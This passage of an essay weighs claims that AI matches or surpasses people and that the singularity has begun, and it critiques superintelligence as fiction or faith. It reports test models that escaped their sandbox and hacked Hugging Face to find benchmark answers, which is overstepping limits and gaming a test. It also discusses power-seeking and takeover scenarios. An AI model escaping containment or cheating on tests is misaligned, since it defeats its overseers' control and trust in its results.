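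This shows that a single scale is possible, but the weights are still partly arbitrary because they depend on the choice of programming language. Suppose that in one language the shortest program for the mathematics environment is 10 bits long and the shortest for physical care is 12. (Real programs would be much longer.) Mathematics then counts four times as much as care, which gives the weights 0.8 and 0.2, and the specialist wins. If the lengths in another language are 12 and 11 bits, care counts twice as much as mathematics, and the all-rounder wins by 60 to about 43. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that for any agent a computer can run, there is a language in which it scores as close to the maximum as anyone likes.

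In practice, nobody can calculate an exact score, because no general method can find the shortest program for every environment. Describing a hospital ward would also take an enormously long program, so an agent's skill there would hardly affect its score, however much it mattered to the patients.

A stricter test is whether a machine is better than every person at everything. Such a machine would have surpassed human intelligence on any reasonable scale, just as an agent that scored 95 in mathematics and 70 in care would beat both the specialist and the all-rounder however the two abilities were weighted. Kelly accepts that machines will exceed people in many ways, but predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". He points out that after 200 years of industry, machines as a group can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, but no single machine beats an average person at every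 physical task.

He also argues that engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialized one. This is a good reason to expect specialized AI systems to outperform general ones, but it doesn't show that people will outperform general AI systems, because people also have general minds and face the same trade-offs.

The stricter test may be too strict to be useful. Humans fail it against squirrels, which are better at finding the acorns they buried, yet humans decide whether the squirrels' forest is cut down. Some abilities matter far more than others for who shapes the future. I. J. Good's loop, for instance, depends on skill at designing machines, not skill at washing patients. Comparing machines and people one ability at a time is therefore more informative.

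### The missing abilities

In *Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, Pietikäinen and Silvén described what AI could not do in about 2018, drawing partly on Gary Marcus's criticisms of deep learning. Some of the things they said it lacked, such as consciousness, are inner states that no performance test can confirm or rule out. Researchers have tested most of the others, and the results vary greatly by ability.

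**Learning from few examples.** ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives players unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so they must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

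On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9%, as the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and affects what the model can keep track of. Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness that treats every company's models alike, and 99.9% with a harness that has features OpenAI designed to manage the model's working memory.

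The standard score is better for comparing companies. But a harness is also part of a machine, so the higher score is relevant to what machines can do, provided the harness contains no hints about these particular games. Even a perfect score would only show that a machine can learn puzzle games quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation does not claim that Astra is human-level AI.

**Resolving ambiguous sentences.** This was the easiest gap to close. A standard test, the Winograd schema, uses sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." A reader who knows about trophies and suitcases sees that "it" means the trophy, and that changing "big" to "small" would make "it" mean the suitcase. Vid Kocijan and colleagues, including Marcus, reported in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) that several systems had passed 90% by 2019, the year Pietikäinen and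 Silvén's book first appeared. They added that this did not show the systems had common sense.

**Multi-step planning.** METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then tests which ones a model can complete. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take people. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that this horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to roughly 12 hours for the leading models of early 2026. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks can't measure longer horizons reliably.

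A model with a 16-hour horizon may work for much less than 16 hours. The horizon is also measured on tasks with a clear goal and an automatic check, so it is weak evidence of how well a model could plan a wedding or run a school, where people disagree about what success means and the plan depends on how others react.

An accident in July 2026 showed that models could also make plans their developers didn't want. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models in a closed environment, with their usual safeguards reduced. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity*, the models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. Few people could have carried out such an attack, but an employee who did would be considered highly unreliable.

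Succeeding half the time isn't good enough for most jobs, so METR also calculates an 80% time horizon. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that 80% horizons were doubling about every four months, so the best models should now do much better.

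Small error rates add up over long tasks. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. Real systems often notice and fix their errors, as people do, but a business that wants to leave one unsupervised still needs to know how often it fails.

High test scores can also make models seem more reliable than they are. The Decoder reports that success rates on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. But OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a widely used version of the test, and found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also found that many of the problems models often failed had checks that rejected correct solutions.

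**Causal reasoning.** A researcher can separate cause from correlation by changing one thing at a time and seeing what happens. *TasteVal*, a test published in October 2026, measures how well AI models choose such experiments and interpret the results. Each model receives eight set problems in AI development, such as selecting training data or making a model resist manipulation. It proposes experiments and uses the results to decide what to try next. The same programming agent runs the experiments for every model.

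Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) ("AI may begin to improve itself earlier than expected") reports a comparison of 20 models with the best attempts of 24 specialists from companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the human result using less than half the computation for experiments, at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt. This efficiency had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, though the estimate ranges from 1.7 to five months.

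The quality of the final results improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months. The problems were also chosen for their quick, easily checked answers, and the specialists may not have been the best in their field. Above all, the models could run experiments. Marcus's example of a disease and a symptom that occur together is harder when doctors have only past records and can't ethically test what causes what.

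Even the optimists put success in household robotics in the future. In June 2025, Altman acknowledged in *The Gentle Singularity* that robots were "not yet walking the streets". The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* notes that the essay forecast robots able to do physical tasks in the real world for 2027. When the company 1X began taking orders for its home robot NEO in October 2025, it planned to have human operators guide the robot remotely through chores it hadn't learned. Homes are difficult for robots because every kitchen is different, mistakes such as dropping a glass can't be undone, and no collection of recorded movements is comparable in size to the text on the internet.

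**Creativity.** The strongest evidence is in mathematics. FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, is a set of very hard problems with answers that a computer can check. When its hardest level, Tier 4, came out in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of the 50 problems. Epoch later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version, missing only one problem. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), it then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

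The corrections explain little of this rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been unanswerable, the best system of July 2025 would have solved less than a tenth of the rest. A more serious concern is that OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems.

That concern doesn't apply to problems that nobody had solved. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model. Kahn (2026) reports in *Welcome to the singularity* that they addressed more than 370 open problems, including some of the most famous conjectures in the field. In *AI #189*, thezvi counts solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, with an average budget of about three hours of computing per problem on OpenAI's "Pro" level. Many of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check step by step, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

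A system that solves problems experts have failed to solve is creative in at least one useful sense. But people posed these problems, and much of the creativity in mathematics lies in inventing new concepts and finding questions worth asking. As of May 2026, according to The Decoder, no AI system had produced a change in AI research as important as the transformer. This is a very high standard that hardly any human researchers have met.

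The table compares the best results with what people can do.

| Ability | Recent evidence | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from few examples | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness | Near the human level in puzzle games; unclear elsewhere |
| Resolving ambiguous sentences | More than 90% on Winograd schemas by 2019 | Similar on short sentences |
| Multi-step planning | Half of software tasks that take people 16 hours | Far better than most people in software; unclear where goals are vague |
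| Reliability | Much shorter horizons at 80% success than at 50% | Still a weakness in long tasks |
| Causal reasoning | Matched specialists in *TasteVal* with less computation | Better at planning some quick experiments; less clear without experiments |
| Household robotics | A home robot that needed remote human help in 2025 | Worse |
| Creativity | Papers on more than 370 open mathematical problems | Better than nearly everyone at solving set problems; unproven at posing them |

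These results fit Kelly's view that abilities don't rise together. The same unevenness appears within a single field. The Decoder describes an Anthropic test in which models try to make a small training program run faster. The average speedup rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Yet on PostTrainBench, which tests how well models can fine-tune other models, the best systems got about half the human score.

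Pietikäinen and Silvén were right that machines lacked these abilities, but machines now have several of them, at least in part. Most of the progress is in tasks where a computer can check the answer, which makes systems easy to train and measure. The remaining gaps are mainly in physical work and long tasks without a clear measure of success. A machine with those gaps does not meet the definition of human-level AI, though it might already be able to do a lot of research.

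### Has the singularity begun?

Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* opens with the claim that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". Altman called existing systems "smarter than people in many ways" and said humanity was close to building superintelligence, but he did not mean that machines had overtaken people at everything. The metaphor suits a change that is under way but still feels normal, since a traveller crosses a black hole's horizon before reaching the centre.

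In July 2026, he went further, saying on the *Relentless* podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." He gave no precise definition, so journalists supplied their own. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) describes the singularity as the point when AI can improve itself. Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) describes it as progress too fast for people to predict or control reliably, and notes that Altman had not announced human-level AI.

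Altman's forecasts suggest that he doesn't use Burkhardt's definition. In 2025, he predicted that AI would exceed human intelligence across the board by 2030, several years after the singularity had begun. His gradual, Kurzweil-like version of the singularity is also hard to disprove. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) points out in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that people could treat every new capability as another sign that the transformation has arrived.

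Elon Musk said in January 2026 that "we have entered the singularity". In July, he wrote "We are in the Singularity" on X, replying to a post about recent advances that included the Hugging Face attack. Kahn and Quiroz-Gutierrez report no definition or argument accompanying either remark, so it is unclear what would show that he is wrong.

Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, were more specific. In an August 2026 letter to investors, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) made public, they wrote that they had "decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity". Lex's *The Robot that ate the GDP of the Internet* quotes their explanation that they had seen "a large inflection in long-run trends", such as a huge increase in the rate of new company formation. This definition is about the economy and doesn't mention any level of machine intelligence. Patrick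 Collison had been more cautious in an interview, where he saw "at least a reasonable chance" that people would look back on early 2026 as the first quarter of the singularity (CEOInterviews' *Patrick Collison on AI singularity*).

Stripe's figures do show an acceleration. Kahn reports that incorporations through Atlas, Stripe's service for starting companies, more than doubled, and that new sign-ups rose 50% in a year. The median new customer in 2026 earned 50% more than the median 2025 customer had at the same stage. The Nasdaq Economic Institute analyzed US Census data and found 20% more one-person firms than in 2025, while the number of larger firms being started hardly changed. One would expect this pattern if AI tools let founders do work they once had to hire people to do.

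However, part of the growth might come from Stripe winning a larger share of new companies, and the Collisons acknowledge in the letter that innovative businesses are more likely to choose Stripe. More people starting businesses is also far from change that nobody can follow. Gizmodo's *What if this was how you found out the singularity has begun* complains that the rise in new firms is the only meaningful evidence in the letter. ftav, in *The silicon god delusion*, objects to its "wooly notions stated with axiomatic certainty". The Collisons' decision may be sensible for planning at Stripe, which has to prepare for more customers whatever the cause, but it is weak evidence of a singularity as anyone else defines it.

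Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the most detailed case in a lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank in Bangkok in October 2026. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* quotes him as saying, "The singularity is here." He cited progress on difficult problems in mathematics, physics and biology. According to Kahn, Clark said Vinge saw the singularity as the moment when AI speeds up science so much that humans struggle to keep up. Vinge's 1993 essay attributes this acceleration to an intelligence greater than any human's, but Clark's definition does not require machines to surpass people in general.

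By this definition, mathematics gives some support to Clark's view. Kahn writes that mathematicians may need months or even years to understand the proofs that OpenAI published in October. But mathematicians don't need laboratory experiments, as many other scientists do. Kelly argued in 2017 that thinking alone can't reveal how cells age, because someone has to run experiments and wait for the cells to respond. Clark himself expected science as a whole to accelerate in "the coming years". According to Exame, he also thinks that AI systems will probably become able to train their own successors in 2027, so on his account the singularity began before they could do this.

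His economic figures also describe a possible future. In an extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists, US output grows from about $31 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030, or roughly 9% a year for four years. Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026) quotes Clark admitting that the figure "sounds very outlandish". Before the same meetings, the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, had given a much smaller estimate, saying that AI could add up to half a percentage point a year to world growth if countries manage it well.

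Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made the most modest of these claims when he said that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity", suggesting that the climb had begun but most of it was still ahead. *Sam Altman, CEO OpenAI*, a report by the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV, dates the remark to May 2026 and adds that Hassabis thought AI could have 100 times the impact of the Industrial Revolution.

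### Who benefits, and who disagrees

All these speakers have money at stake. OpenAI was preparing to go public when Altman spoke, and Musk owns a competing AI company. The Collisons used their letter to justify buying OpenRouter, which directs customers' requests to different AI models, for a reported $7 billion to $8 billion. Anthropic planned to go public in November, a month after Clark's lecture, and its revenue had risen 45% in the third quarter to $16.8 billion, according to ABC Color's *Anthropic aboga por compartir mecanismos de seguridad a falta de regulación común* (2026) ("Anthropic advocates sharing safety mechanisms in the absence of common regulation"). Google sells AI models and the computing power to run them.

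Investors who believe that the singularity has begun will probably pay more for shares in such companies, so the announcements deserve less weight than the results behind them. Still, commercial interest doesn't explain everything the speakers say. Clark also told governments that companies alone shouldn't make the decisions about AI, and called for the industry to develop and share ways to slow AI down. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, profits enormously from enthusiasm about AI but dismissed talk of the singularity as speculation and invention, according to Știrile ProTV.

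Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the Hugging Face attack was not proof of the singularity. The models had escaped their test environment, but they were still pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could shut them down. For the singularity, Jackson would also expect AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. These are good reasons not to treat the attack as the start of an independent intelligence. But Jackson requires more than most definitions of the singularity do, since they don't say where a machine's goals must come from.

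Gary Marcus still maintained in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra is not human-level AI, after its high scores in mathematics and puzzle games. The unevenness of the results supports him. His comparison of Altman's growing promises to those of Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the fraudulent blood-testing company Theranos (IBTimes UK), is less relevant because it concerns Altman's credibility rather than results that other people can check. Gamblers were also doubtful in July about human-level AI, when prices on the prediction market Polymarket implied only an 11% chance that OpenAI would announce it by the end of the year.

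Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who now runs a company developing a different kind of AI, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (Alliancy, *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, September 2026). He argues that a system needs a model of how the physical world behaves, which text alone doesn't provide. The mathematical results don't refute this, because a system can prove theorems without being able to load a dishwasher. A robot built mainly on a language model would be better evidence against him if it could do a day's housework in an unfamiliar home.

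## Is superintelligence speculative fiction?

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so every description of one is speculative, but calling it fiction is a stronger claim. Critics who do so may object to where the idea came from, how little evidence supports it, why people believe it, or whom it benefits. The objection about evidence is the most serious. It is fair when applied to detailed stories about what a superintelligence would do, but it has become weaker against the claim that machines can surpass people.

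### An idea from science fiction

Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* calls the singularity "Sci-Fi's Faith-Based Initiative" in its subtitle and stresses that Vinge was an acclaimed novelist as well as a computer scientist. Stories about machines that overpower people are much older than Vinge's essay. Goode (2018), in *Life, but not as we know it*, traces them from Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", to the murderous computers of *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*.

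The history only partly supports the critics, since Turing and Good were not novelists. Even if they had been, that wouldn't settle whether their ideas were true. H. G. Wells wrote about a time machine, which nobody has built, but he also described atomic bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. The physicist Leo Szilard read that novel in 1932 and thought of the nuclear chain reaction the following year.

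A better version of the complaint is that fiction affects which possibilities people consider. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, a critical survey of speculation about AI, Grba (2025) notes that science fiction has inspired several generations of engineers and that some college courses use it to teach computer science. He worries that the genre makes certain concepts attractive whether or not they are sound, and crowds out alternatives. Goode similarly thinks mainstream films have encouraged people to see technology as either serving or enslaving us. People who think in those terms may overlook less dramatic outcomes, such as a world with many specialized systems and no single ruler.

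But sceptics who dismiss a risk because it sounds like a film are relying on fiction as much as people who believe in it for that reason. Goode observes that journalists use "Skynet", the computer system in *The Terminator*, both to frighten readers about AI and to mock anyone who seems frightened.

### Can an author write a mind greater than the author's?

Early in his career, Vinge tried to write a story about a person with superhuman intelligence. He recalled that the magazine editor John W. Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

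In his 1993 essay, Vinge described this as a problem for the whole genre. Writers who tried to extrapolate technology carefully felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once place the unknowable millions of years away, but now even a story about an interplanetary empire seemed to lie beyond the wall.

If Vinge was right that the singularity was an obstacle to writing stories, a novelist had professional reasons to hope it wasn't real. This counts slightly against the charge that the idea is fiction.

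However, his remark also gives readers a reason to distrust the stories that people do write. If no author can portray a superhuman mind, then the machines in novels and films are human minds with unusual powers. A novelist can portray a faster thinker by taking a month to work out what a fictional detective deduces in a minute, but this doesn't help with an insight that the novelist could never have had. A detailed account of how a superintelligence would carry out its plans is therefore doubtful.

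Some recent defenders of the idea deliberately write fiction. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story about an invented company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over AI research. It has two endings, one of them disastrous. Its events have dates, so readers can compare them with what happens. Goode defends such writing more generally, arguing that people need "evocative stories" as well as knowledge before they will take part in a debate about something so technical.

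### Imagining is not evidence

In 2008, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that being able to picture a future doesn't show that it is likely, or even possible. He was writing in the *IEEE Spectrum* special report that also contained Nordmann's *Singular Simplicity*. As a child, he had heard about domed cities, commuting by jet pack and nuclear-powered cars, and none of them had arrived.

Psychologists have good evidence that vivid stories mislead people about probability. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two superpowers would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability. This is a mistake, because two events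 can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen. A story like *AI 2027* can have the same effect, since each extra detail makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as written.

Pinker's examples are less helpful because they mainly show that a possible technology may never become popular. Engineers have built working jet packs, but few people want to pay for one or risk flying it to work. Superhuman AI would have plenty of buyers, although that doesn't guarantee anyone can build it.

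A list of failed predictions is also no fairer a sample than a list of successful ones. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2020) gives an example of a prediction that came true. In 1983, the US military research agency DARPA suggested it might launch land, sea and air vehicles that could carry out attacks autonomously. Hubert Dreyfus and two co-authors ridiculed this as "fantasy" in a 1986 book. According to Müller, such weapons now exist, at least for targets that are easy to identify, such as missiles, planes and ships. Pinker was right that imagination is not evidence for a technology, but the fact that a technology sounds like fantasy doesn't count against it.

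### Nordmann's "if" and "then"

Nordmann (2007) explains in *If and Then* how an imagined future can come to be treated as fact. A writer begins a sentence with something that might happen and ends it with a consequence that needs attention now, having forgotten that the first part was only a possibility.

His clearest example concerns ageing. It is reasonable to say that *if* people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. But some enthusiasts go on to suggest that anyone who doubts the research today is an accomplice to murder. The second claim treats a remote possibility as something scientists could deliver if their critics stepped aside.

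Most of Nordmann's examples come from debates about using nanotechnology to enhance people, but he thinks that writers on AI do the same thing. They have several ways to make the "if" disappear:

- **Extending a curve.** In 2002, people could send 2 bits per minute to a computer through a brain–machine interface. By 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. The draft minutes of one workshop suggested that, at a similar rate of progress, such devices might match natural speech by 2020.
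- **Calling the new thing old.** The bioethicist Arthur Caplan described farming, plumbing and clothes as attempts to transcend human nature, which makes radical enhancement look like the next small step. Nordmann replies that plumbing makes the world easier for limited human beings to live in, and doesn't remove their limits.
- **Shifting the burden of proof.** Bostrom wrote that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption that could well be false, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann compares this to creationists who demand that biologists either prove evolution absolutely or accept creationism as an equal.

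He then gives three reasons to reject this kind of reasoning. It relies on a trick, so careful people shouldn't accept it. It also wastes scarce moral attention on incredible futures while present technologies go unexamined. Finally, he thinks the questions it raises make no sense. One such question is whether a world of transformed, perhaps immortal, people would be good. There is no fixed human nature to judge it by, and asking it means assuming that today's values will no longer apply. People could impose those values on the future anyway or stop judging altogether, but he finds neither acceptable. He would rather ask why anyone should accept a particular technological promise now.

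He offers global warming as a contrast. The public and politicians satisfied themselves that the trend was real or highly plausible, and only then looked for ways to slow it. They didn't have to assume any scientific breakthrough.

### How well does the argument hold up?

Nordmann describes the trick accurately, and his description fits some writing about superintelligence, but his comparison of Bostrom with creationists is unfair. Bostrom asked people to consider a possibility, which is different from giving it equal odds. The phrase "could well" is the weak point in the passage, because it implies a substantial probability and Bostrom gives no evidence for one there.

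Brain–machine interfaces have also turned out to be a poor example for Nordmann. In 2023, two research teams reported implants that let paralysed people produce 62 and 78 words per minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. The workshop's guess was too optimistic, but much closer than one would expect from what Nordmann later called "mindless extrapolation". He was right that the devices wouldn't read thoughts, since the implants decode the patient's attempts to speak.

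His claim that the questions make no sense is more convincing about life after a singularity than about disaster, because people don't need a theory of post-human values to know that they don't want to be killed.

The comparison with global warming was a strong argument in 2007, when there was no measured trend in general machine ability comparable to the temperature record. By 2026, researchers were measuring the length of the software tasks AI systems could complete and the number of unsolved mathematical problems they could solve. By Nordmann's own standard, these measurements make it reasonable to ask whether the trends will continue, but they don't justify assuming that the trends will end in superintelligence.

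### Keeping the "if"

Conditional reasoning about an uncertain event is legitimate as long as the calculation includes the uncertainty. A Dutch engineer can ask how high a dike would have to be if a once-in-10,000-years storm came, without believing that it will come this winter.

For AI, the probability of one kind of disaster could be written as

P(disaster) = P(*H*) × P(*S* | *H*) × P(*D* | *H* and *S*)

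where *H* means that machines reach the human level, *S* that superintelligence follows, and *D* that it causes a disaster. The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose, purely for illustration, that the three values are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The probability of disaster is then 0.06, or 6%. A writer who forgets both "ifs" treats *H* and *S* as certain and reports 30%, which is five times too high. Nordmann's argument is a good objection to the 30%. But a 6% chance of a global disaster would still justify a lot of work to prevent it.

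The values are hard to choose because nobody has a record of superintelligences comparable to Dutch engineers' long records of storms. Müller argues that the singularity deserves discussion even if it is very improbable, because the effects would be enormous and those who dismiss it might be wrong. This is right up to a point. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to an expected 80 million deaths, but a one-in-a-billion chance amounts to eight. If a tiny probability were always enough, people would also have to prepare for every imaginable disaster. Defenders therefore need some evidence that the probability isn't negligible.

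Brundage (2015), reviewing Bostrom's book in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, thinks it defeats the "null hypothesis" that people can ignore the risks of superintelligence for now. Bostrom summarized expert opinion cautiously. He wrote that human-level AI had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, that superintelligence might follow fairly soon, and that the outcome could range from extremely good to human extinction.

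Brundage also answers critics who point to what current systems can't do. Bostrom's case doesn't require superintelligence to be close. If it takes decades to learn how to make such a system safe, researchers have to start decades before anyone can build one.

The review doesn't treat the matter as settled. Brundage reports three doubts:

- The economist Robin Hanson thinks that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so there is no single place to improve it and no obvious way for one project to outrun the rest of the world.
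- Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence of a strong link between the funding of a technology and its rate of progress. If extra effort doesn't reliably buy progress, machines that add effort to AI research may not speed it up much either.
- Yoshua Bengio suspected that AI research might run into a wall of growing complexity, which could also explain why whales and elephants, with bigger brains than ours, are not superintelligent.

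These are ordinary disagreements about economics and computer science, unlike arguments about a novel, and evidence could change people's minds about them. Bengio, for one, later signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

Grba is much less impressed by Bostrom. He objects that Bostrom assumes superintelligence is obviously possible and never explains how it would emerge. That is too harsh, because the book describes several possible routes, including faster emulations of human brains, genetic enhancement, and networks of people and machines. A fairer objection is that nobody knows whether any of them will work.

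Grba also sees no reason why software built to pursue a fixed goal would make domination its ultimate purpose. Bostrom doesn't claim that it would. He argues, as Brundage explains, that systems with very different goals have similar reasons to protect themselves and acquire resources, so a system might seek power only as a means to its goal. In a small example of this, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 to find a test's answers.

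Claims about an uncertain future are not all equally credible. Seth Baum argues in *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018) that the debate already contains much misinformation, which could lead developers and governments to make bad decisions. He emphasizes preventing it over correcting it because people often keep false beliefs after being corrected. A claim about what experts think can be false today, whatever machines do later. Examples are Pietikäinen and Silvén's statement that most researchers consider human-like AI impossible and any claim that experts agree on 2045.

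### Is it a faith?

Several critics compare belief in the singularity to religion. Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) do so most precisely in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, where they distinguish three attitudes to things that are momentous and unseen. A *rationalist* asks for a proof or at least a good argument, an *empiricist* asks to perceive the thing directly, and a *fideist* believes without evidence or even against it. They claim that the arguments for the singularity fail and that nobody has perceived it, so those who expect it within a century or so are fideists.

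This confuses having a bad argument with having none. A commenter in *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture*, an online discussion, noted that the paper sets out to debunk arguments for the singularity, which is odd if believers rely on faith. People who accept Good's reasoning about machines that design machines have reasons for their belief, even if that reasoning is mistaken. The demand for direct perception is also too strict for any forecast. Vinge replied that pure rationalism is not much use outside mathematics. People who plan for the future have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each.

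Bringsjord and Bringsjord did offer one observation against the singularity, writing in 2011 that a sharp toddler "makes a mockery" of any machine that tries to communicate in natural language. This was reasonable given the programs of the time, but it is no longer true. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold five-minute typed conversations with a person and a language model at the same time. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. If machines' inability to converse was evidence against the singularity in 2011, the fact that they now can should be some evidence for it.

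In a 2016 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi described "singularitarians" as a church with three dogmas: that superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, that it may come to dominate humanity, and that people alive today have a primary duty to prevent this or make it benign. He also mocked an opposing church of "AItheists", who are sure that machines can never really think. His best argument distinguishes two uses of the word "could". Someone who already feels ill and says "I could be sick tomorrow" is describing a real prospect, while "I could be a butterfly dreaming that it is human" is only a logical possibility. Floridi thought that superintelligence was also only a logical possibility. Whether it is a real prospect depends on evidence about machines, and there is far more of that evidence now than in 2016.

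Other writers look for the idea's origins in religion. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci argues that the belief that people will upload their minds into transcendent machines comes from Jewish and Christian ideas about the end of the world. Goode cites the philosopher John Gray among the critics who liken such beliefs to Gnosticism, an ancient religious movement whose followers believed the spirit should escape the material world. In *The Immortalization Commission* (2011), Gray treats hopes like Kurzweil's as part of a long attempt to use science to overcome death.

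The resemblance to religion is real. Goode describes a television documentary in which the physicist Michio Kaku tells a cheering audience, some of them waving toy lightsabers, that merging with machines will make people "like the Gods". A religious background may well explain why this version of the story is popular in the West, but it doesn't explain all expectations of superhuman machines. In the 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, researchers from Asia gave machines a 50% chance of outdoing people at every task within about 30 years, while those from North America gave the same chance within about 74 years. If Christian ideas about the apocalypse were behind such forecasts, one would expect the North Americans to give the earlier date. Geraci could reply that he is explaining hopes of transcendence, not estimates of dates.

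Shermer, a well-known sceptic about the paranormal, becomes suspicious when prophets say that the biggest event in history will happen in their own lifetimes. He would like to see someone predict such an event for a distant year like 2525. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested a version of this reasonable suspicion in 2012, using 95 dated predictions of AI. They found no sign that people tended to place AI just before their own deaths, but over a third of the predictions fell 15 to 25 years after they were made, for experts and amateurs alike. A date in that range is close enough to excite people, yet the forecaster won't soon have to explain a failed prediction.

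Kenyon Review's *About the "Singularity"* (2013) takes a more literary view, suggesting that asking whether Kurzweil's idea is true misunderstands prophecy, whose value lies in what it reveals about the prophet's view of human beings. This reading is interesting but too generous to Kurzweil as a forecaster, because he named years, and people who rely on them need to know whether he was right.

### What would change anyone's mind?

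Belief in the singularity resembles a faith in at least one respect if no observation could count against it, and that depends on how the claim is worded. The claim that machines will surpass people one day can come true, but it can't be refuted, because a believer can always wait longer. A single success would refute the claim that machines will never surpass people, but no number of failures could prove it. Both claims become fully testable once they include a deadline and a definition of success.

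In 2002, Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. Kurzweil bet that one would, and Kapor bet against it. Their rules call for hours of conversation with each contestant, which makes the test much harder than a five-minute one.

In 1993, Vinge also predicted that as the singularity approached, automation would take over more and more skilled jobs and radical ideas would spread faster. He thought new ideas already took only about 18 months to become common, down from decades, though he admitted that he might be losing his imagination with age. These signs are too vague to be good tests, because they could appear without a singularity. He also expected hardware to stall in the early 2000s if minds were harder to build than he believed. That was a better test because he could have failed it, but hardware kept improving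 and he passed.

Some sceptics argue no better than the most careless believers. Logan and Braga (2020), who edited the essay collection *AI and the Singularity*, admit that it contains "much wishful thinking and imagination" and little trustworthy data. Yet they conclude from a single episode in astronomy that AI by itself "will never entirely replace human intelligence".

In 2017, a detector at Hanford, in Washington state, picked up gravitational waves from two merging neutron stars. The software had thrown out the matching signal from a second detector, in Louisiana, because of a glitch there, and a third detector, in Italy, was badly placed to receive the waves. Reed Essick, a scientist, went through the Louisiana data himself and found the signal. This shows that astronomers were right to check their software in 2017, but it can't establish permanent limits on what software can do.

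Sceptics who say superintelligence will never exist would be easier to take seriously if more of them said in advance what would prove them wrong. Many don't, and after a machine succeeds at a task, they may decide that the task never required intelligence. Believers do something similar when a predicted date passes and they choose a later one.

### Who gains from the story?

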